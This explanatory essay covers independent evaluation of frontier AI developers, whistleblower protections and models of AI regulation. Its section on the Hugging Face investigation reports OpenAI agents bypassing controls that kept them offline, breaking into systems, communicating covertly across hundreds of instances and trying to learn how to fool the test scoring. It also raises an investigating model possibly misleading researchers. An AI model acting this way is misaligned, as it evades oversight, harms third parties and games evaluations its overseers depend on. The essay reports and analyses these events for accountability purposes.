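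METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

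METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Anyone who read only the verdict would have learned that METR had agreed again, but not that Anthropic had failed to make its case.

### Assessing companies instead of models

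A review tied to a release can come too late, since a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers get it, and some models are never released. METR therefore tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start running inside these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission.

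METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report last. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR was therefore more independent than in some earlier work, where it had needed a company's approval for the report itself.

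However, any company could leave without public notice any time before it approved its information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing something it disliked. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

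METR acknowledged these limits and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Its need for good relations with the companies affected both the rules and smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. Customers and regulators would find such comparisons useful, but a company that expected to come last would have good reason to leave.

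### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI confirmed that the models had broken into parts of its own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study why the models had behaved as they did.

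According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers arrived on 29 July expecting to stay two days. They had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss agents that had helped in other ways. In their drafts, the researchers pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300, more than four times what they would have had if the investigation had ended on schedule.

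With the fuller records, the researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

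Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and the researchers concluded that these agents probably wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. If only one agent had gone wrong, OpenAI could have looked for a fault in that agent's run. But hundreds of agents organised themselves around a shared way of cheating, which suggests a problem with how the company trains and tests models.

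OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI and the outside evaluators published on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, while the outside evaluators quoted enough to show how agents justified joining the attack.

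METR had proposed rules for such investigations on 28 July, a day before the first visit. The Decoder lists the access METR considered necessary. The researchers at OpenAI got some of it:

| What METR wanted | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
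| Staff interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

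OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR marked this removal and stated that the report noted any other removals important to METR's conclusions.

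The three researchers had too many records to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. They could not have done the work in six days without AI help, but instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers found that the model often accepted an agent's own view of its actions too readily, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand.

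METR also worried that a harsh report would discourage other developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this concern had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its findings. Some critics of the terms want investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Such investigators would not depend on developers' invitations, so they would not need to worry about losing future ones.

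### Putting evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that he promised outsiders lasting access to Anthropic's safety practices. The evaluators would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes them having desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with staff. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

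Amodei argued that published documents are not enough, however long they are. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could look at what the company had left out.

OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reports. In OpenAI's version, the company and the assessor would agree on scope and access before testing began. The assessor would control its findings and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, while the company could protect sensitive information. Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

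Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The request for protection matters because a company can punish an evaluator by no longer inviting it, without suing or threatening it.

In private negotiations, the companies offered evaluators less than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded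 at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text and said that removing confidential information was standard practice. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

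These statements can be reconciled, because a company can give up control of the text and still control much of what it contains by deciding which facts are confidential. Information about how a model was trained, for example, may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model is dangerous. The evaluator's freedom therefore depends on how narrowly the contract defines confidential information, and on whether the evaluator can object in public.

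The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what, but in August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Barring evaluators from working for two developers at once would reduce the risk of leaks, but few organisations can do this work, and one that sees several companies can more easily notice when one of them is doing something unusual.

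### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have employee-level access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

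Only METR was in the top tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic would generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it. The team also could not share its work with other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

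METR could publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic had no veto and could require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what had been removed. These terms restricted publication far less than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

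The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access. Anthropic's employees could share information with METR as they would with a colleague, but this permission did not guarantee them privacy. Staff have reason to want that guarantee, since one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR.

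Anthropic set four conditions for anyone who evaluates frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Evaluators in its lowest tier do not have that freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic planned to consider widening its access and publication rights afterwards. A new evaluator may need time to learn what is sensitive, but SecureBio would be writing its review while hoping for wider rights from the company it was reviewing, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have approved a hostile review.

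### Independence, capacity and bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators send people in to find dangerous practices before they hurt the public. AI developers have the same advantage over outsiders. The comparison is a good argument for letting evaluators in, but it is less useful for judging their independence, and Anthropic admitted it was imperfect.

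METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company can also influence an evaluation before it starts by choosing a sympathetic evaluator.

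The evaluation team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator. Krell expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and wanted their number to grow as the models became more capable, but he still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed it as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

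Krell is right that six people cannot check everything, but small teams can answer narrow questions. Three researchers changed the public understanding of the Hugging Face attack in six days, but they had a defined incident to study and staff who answered their questions. A resident team also has to decide where to look, and finding nothing in the places it had time to examine is weak evidence about the rest of the company.

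METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for assessing AI developers, but it does accept free use of their models. It valued this use at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of the around $71 million in funding commitments it reported in August 2026 for the previous six months. METR could pay for this use itself, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

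Faculty is in a different position, because Accenture is a business. A consultancy may hope to sell other services to a company it assesses, and a critical report could cost it more than the fee for the assessment. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Reputation gives a firm some reason to be honest, but that may not outweigh the wish to keep a client. Economists have studied this question through experiments on how auditors are paid.

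Critics also suspect that METR is too close to Anthropic, and Clubic questioned how independent the embedded team could be. There are grounds for concern, because METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before embedding staff there, and it openly tries to protect its relationships with developers. Each of its reviews from October 2025 and May 2026 also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

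That agreement does not prove bias, because the conclusions may have been right. METR's criticism of the staff survey is better evidence of how it behaves, since a reviewer that mainly wanted to please would be unlikely to report that the company's evidence was inadequate. It is harder to detect what METR decided not to investigate or publish, such as the unflattering claims it left out of its report on the four companies.

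### When an evaluator reports bad news

On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down while the study was under way.

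The finding bears on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose threshold for automated research depends partly on whether automation has doubled the rate of AI progress. METR's central estimate was that the rate had doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

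Outsiders could do little to check this. At the low end of METR's range, progress had not doubled and the threshold was not met. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from presenting more detailed estimates and removed some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

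His argument has some force, because a method for speeding up AI research is not an ordinary trade secret. But it could justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, and would justify secrecy most strongly for the most serious findings. The study was also separate from METR's embedded work and began before it, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redaction rules it announced in October.

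McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood under the policy. It is unclear whether METR's report influenced Anthropic's decision later that month to postpone its next main training run. METR could publish its estimate and its staff could argue that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, but under the policy Anthropic makes that determination.

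## Employees who take safety concerns outside the company

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly dismissed the warnings, saying that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats recounted this in a letter to Sam Altman, citing the New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Greg Casar, one of the Democrats, had written to OpenAI before, and the lawmakers complained that the company's reply of 31 August had left out the warnings. Employees can often tell outsiders what to ask a company.

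### Exit, voice and the channels

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice such employees face. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A believable threat to leave makes managers listen. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics, although loyalty keeps some of them there longer.

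Some employees deal with outsiders as part of their job. In *Boundary Spanning Roles and Organization Structure* (1977), Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker identified two functions of such employees, filtering incoming information and representing the organisation to others. A researcher who helps METR investigate an incident does both and has to judge in every conversation how much to say.

The table lists the channels, mainly those under US law, in order of distance from an employee's manager. It includes SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

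| Channel | What protects the employee | What information may lawfully pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal hotline | Company policy, and laws against retaliation if the report concerns a breach of law or, under SB 53, a catastrophic danger | Almost anything the recipient has clearance to see |
| Board committee | Much the same, though the statutes name managers and investigators more clearly than directors | Almost anything relevant to the committee's work |
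| Outside evaluator | Mostly company policy and the evaluator's contract | Whatever the company has authorised |
| Regulator or attorney general | Laws against retaliation, if the subject qualifies | Evidence of a suspected breach, including trade secrets given in confidence |
| Press | Very little in the US, more in the EU | Public facts and opinions; passing on confidential material usually breaks a contract |

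Internal channels depend on the company passing bad news upwards. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions to OpenAI, including when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the summer's breaches. For disclosures outside the company, a federal law lets people share trade secrets in confidence with government officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law. The evaluator METR is neither, so an employee who talks to it relies heavily on the employer's permission.

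### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Balesni was trying to get several companies to preserve monitorability, people's ability to check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In July, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing.

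*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what came before. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

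On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

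OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied ever firing anyone, including these three, for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

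The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that the company didn't specify what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of a leak.

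On 8 October the three published a letter addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces its three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the firings as a pretext for backing away.
2. It should preserve the monitorability of frontier models.
3. It should keep supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

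The letter also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz observed that agreeing was easy for the company, since it was unlikely to announce that it opposed open dialogue.

Nobody outside the dispute can say what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether it was secret. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee can break a rule about channels without revealing a secret, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but its silence leaves the remaining staff unable to tell which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account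 is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, though frightened employees would be unlikely to say so publicly. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, with a reply due by 13 November.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, so it did not abandon the first recommendation, but it did less well on the third. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. All three dismissed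 researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge of access close to an employee's.

### The 2024 agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI's exit papers had required departing employees not to disparage the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and told former staff that it would not enforce them.

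Concern for reputation, as well as money, could keep people quiet. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, had signed such an agreement but recalled that financial penalties never affected her decisions. She wanted to be known for keeping her agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information, though she assumed she could still make reasonable factual criticisms. She still had that reason to be discreet after the agreement was withdrawn.

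In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. Their most contested request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated.

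Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Neither met the request for an independent body. Senators were also unsure how the company treated internal critics, and in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz they asked whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

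One dismissal from that spring resembles those of 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking, while he maintains that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* stresses that this is only his side. The dispute over the exit agreements was easier to resolve because they were standard documents, and once people could read them, the company had to defend the wording or withdraw it. The decisive evidence about an individual dismissal may be in a confidential personnel file.

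### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had helped to alarm him. Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed pacing after he left, although more than a thousand employees had already called for it in July. His resignation probably brought the employees' demand to public attention. His resignation also depended on people who had stayed in their jobs, since METR could not have written its report without OpenAI staff such as Korbak.

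Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on the same day as the fired researchers' letter. When someone leaves, the company loses their skills and the benefit of their good reputation, and they no longer need to please its managers. If Hirschman is right that managers fear losing valued people, enough departures could also force a company to change.

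The main argument for staying is that a former employee soon knows less than a current one. Korbak could complain inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, and Balesni could present a proposal to the chief scientist. If everyone with such worries left, people who worry less would do the testing. Confidentiality duties continue after someone resigns, so leaving gives an employee more freedom to express opinions than to publish evidence.

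The case for staying weakens when managers ignore warnings or dismiss the people who give them. But individual resignations put little pressure on a company, because it can replace one researcher at a time. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave together, and almost none of them had to go. Safety staff have not made a similar collective threat. Wang estimated that the July letter's signatories made up 8% to 10% of employees at the frontier companies, but signing a petition is much easier than risking one's job and shares.

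### What whistleblower laws cover

In June, two House members drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which would give AI whistleblowers federal protection, but Congress has not passed it. The table compares the draft with SB 53 and with the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal draft |
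|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in the fields covered | Breaches of federal law related to AI |
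| Who can receive it | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Internal channels and authorities, and the public in some circumstances | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation, with penalties that each country sets | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

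SB 53 comes closest to what the 2024 letter asked for, because it protects warnings about dangers that may be legal. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. But a product engineer who discovers a problem may not count as a covered employee.

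Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the employer's action. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If a case like the OpenAI dismissals met the law's conditions, the company would have to explain its reasons to a judge. A complaint to a manager about inadequate monitoring might meet those conditions, but talking to METR would not, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients. The state attorney general is on the list. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, so that office would be interested in an employee's evidence.

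The Obernolte and Trahan federal draft would protect more people than California's SB 53, but for fewer kinds of report. It would not protect an employee who reported a lawful but reckless test. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would also cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating model development. A company could argue that this displaces SB 53's whistleblower rules, and an employee could reply that those rules regulate employment. If the company won, staff could lose their protection for reporting dangers that involve no violation of the law.

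Another gap in the draft is that its whistleblower section does not list licensed outside auditors among the people to whom staff can safely report, even though large developers would have to give those auditors access to their personnel. The draft's remedies may also be less generous than they look for employees whose shares are worth far more than their salaries, because much would depend on whether a court counted lost equity as back pay or damages.

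In the EU, a person who goes public keeps their protection if authorities have failed to act in time, or if the public interest faces an imminent or manifest danger. The employer has to justify any harm that follows a report. These rules mainly help people who work under an EU country's employment law, and most staff at the American frontier developers do not.

### Secrets and rules for talking to evaluators

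None of these laws settles what a company should let its staff tell an evaluator. Some secrets deserve protection for safety reasons. If an employee published working instructions for making weapons to prove that a model could provide them, the disclosure would cause the harm they were warning about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

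Concerns about model architecture are harder to disclose safely. Balesni worried that new designs would make models impossible to monitor, but designs are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic generally withholds them even from METR because they might leak, and publicising such a design could encourage rivals to copy it. Yet if nobody may mention the design, a company can give up its best means of supervising its models without any outsider noticing. A partial solution is to let employees disclose a design's effect on monitoring without explaining how the design works. For example, an employee could tell an evaluator that the next model will write down half as much of its reasoning.

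Employees cannot safely guess what they may discuss with outside evaluators, so they need clear rules. These would have to specify which staff may talk to which evaluators, whether each conversation needs permission, and which categories of information are off limits. They would also name someone who decides doubtful cases within a day or so, and a person outside the management line to whom staff can appeal. The rules would specify which messaging apps to use and how long to keep messages, since Korbak regards disappearing messages as basic security practice while OpenAI counted them against him. METR wants private interviews, so the rules would also have to establish whether managers can attend or read the notes, and whether the evaluator can use what it hears without the company's confirmation. The rules should not restrict reports to regulators.

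Clear rules about speaking to evaluators could still be too restrictive. Requiring a company lawyer to be present, for example, would stop most useful conversations. The rules would also need to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate leaks and require the company to give dismissed employees its reasons in writing. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they never received a written explanation of what they had done wrong.

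## Voluntary commitments and legal requirements

A developer could set its own rules for how its staff talk to evaluators, agree on rules with its rivals, or follow rules set by law. Rules on testing, release decisions and audits can arise in the same three ways. Who wrote a rule matters most when the rule becomes burdensome, because whoever wrote it can usually change it.

### From a company's promise to a government licence

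Under self-governance, a company or industry writes and applies its own safety rules and can change them. Compliance means meeting requirements that someone else sets and can enforce. Several arrangements combine the two.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The company and anyone it invites | Customers, staff and the press, by damaging its reputation |
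| Agreement among firms | The firms together | The firms, or a body they set up | The other firms, for instance by expelling a member |
| Management-based regulation | Lawmakers list what a plan must cover, and the company writes the plan | A regulator or outside auditors | A regulator or court |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with a regulator's approval | The company's compliance staff, whom the regulator inspects | A regulator or court |
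| Licensing | The government | The government, or testers it recognises | The government, by refusing or withdrawing permission |

Under licensing, a company needs government approval before going ahead, whereas under the other arrangements it can go ahead until someone stops it.

Under enforced self-regulation, a model from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, each company drafts rules suited to its own operations, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspections. If managers overrule them, the head of compliance has to tell the regulator, and a court can punish the company for breaking its own approved rules. OpenAI's leaders can reject a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group without the public ever learning of it, but under this model a regulator would be told.

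Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to start with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines and the loss of a licence only if a company resists. Companies cooperate early because they believe regulators would impose the later penalties. AI developers may doubt this. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, so a threat to shut down a leading developer might not be credible. But his administration did make Anthropic wait for permission to redeploy Mythos.

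### Why regulators ask for plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a regulator can intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes what a firm does, such as which filter it fits to a chimney. A performance-based rule limits the result, such as how much smoke comes out. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, but lets the firm decide the plan's technical content.

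Technology-based rules work well when firms operate in similar ways and their methods stay the same for years, and performance-based rules work well when the regulator can measure results cheaply. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules.

Learned systems fit that description fairly well. A regulator cannot prescribe a safe design, because nobody knows of a training method that reliably produces one, and the methods change with every generation of models. Nor can it fully measure the outcome, because catastrophes are too rare to count and test results are only a proxy. The fit is weaker in one respect, because frontier developers are few and do broadly similar work, so the variety a regulator faces comes mostly from change over time.

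Even defining an accident is hard. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill seems not to cover it, even though its drafters had the details of the attack.

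An AI developer's safety framework, which sets out hazards, thresholds, tests and planned responses, resembles the safety plan that an American meat plant must write. Inspectors used to check meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the steps in its process where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each step, monitor it, keep records and plan its response if something went wrong. The department doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but it can act against a plant whose plan is inadequate or whose meat is contaminated. Meat producers have a big advantage over AI developers, because they know that enough heat kills bacteria and a laboratory can check a sample, while no developer knows of an equivalent limit that would make an AI model safe.

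Coglianese and Lazer therefore attach conditions to their case. The government must understand its goal well enough to specify what a good plan covers, and firms must be able to find solutions more cheaply than officials could. The regulator must also be able to make firms plan seriously and carry out their plans.

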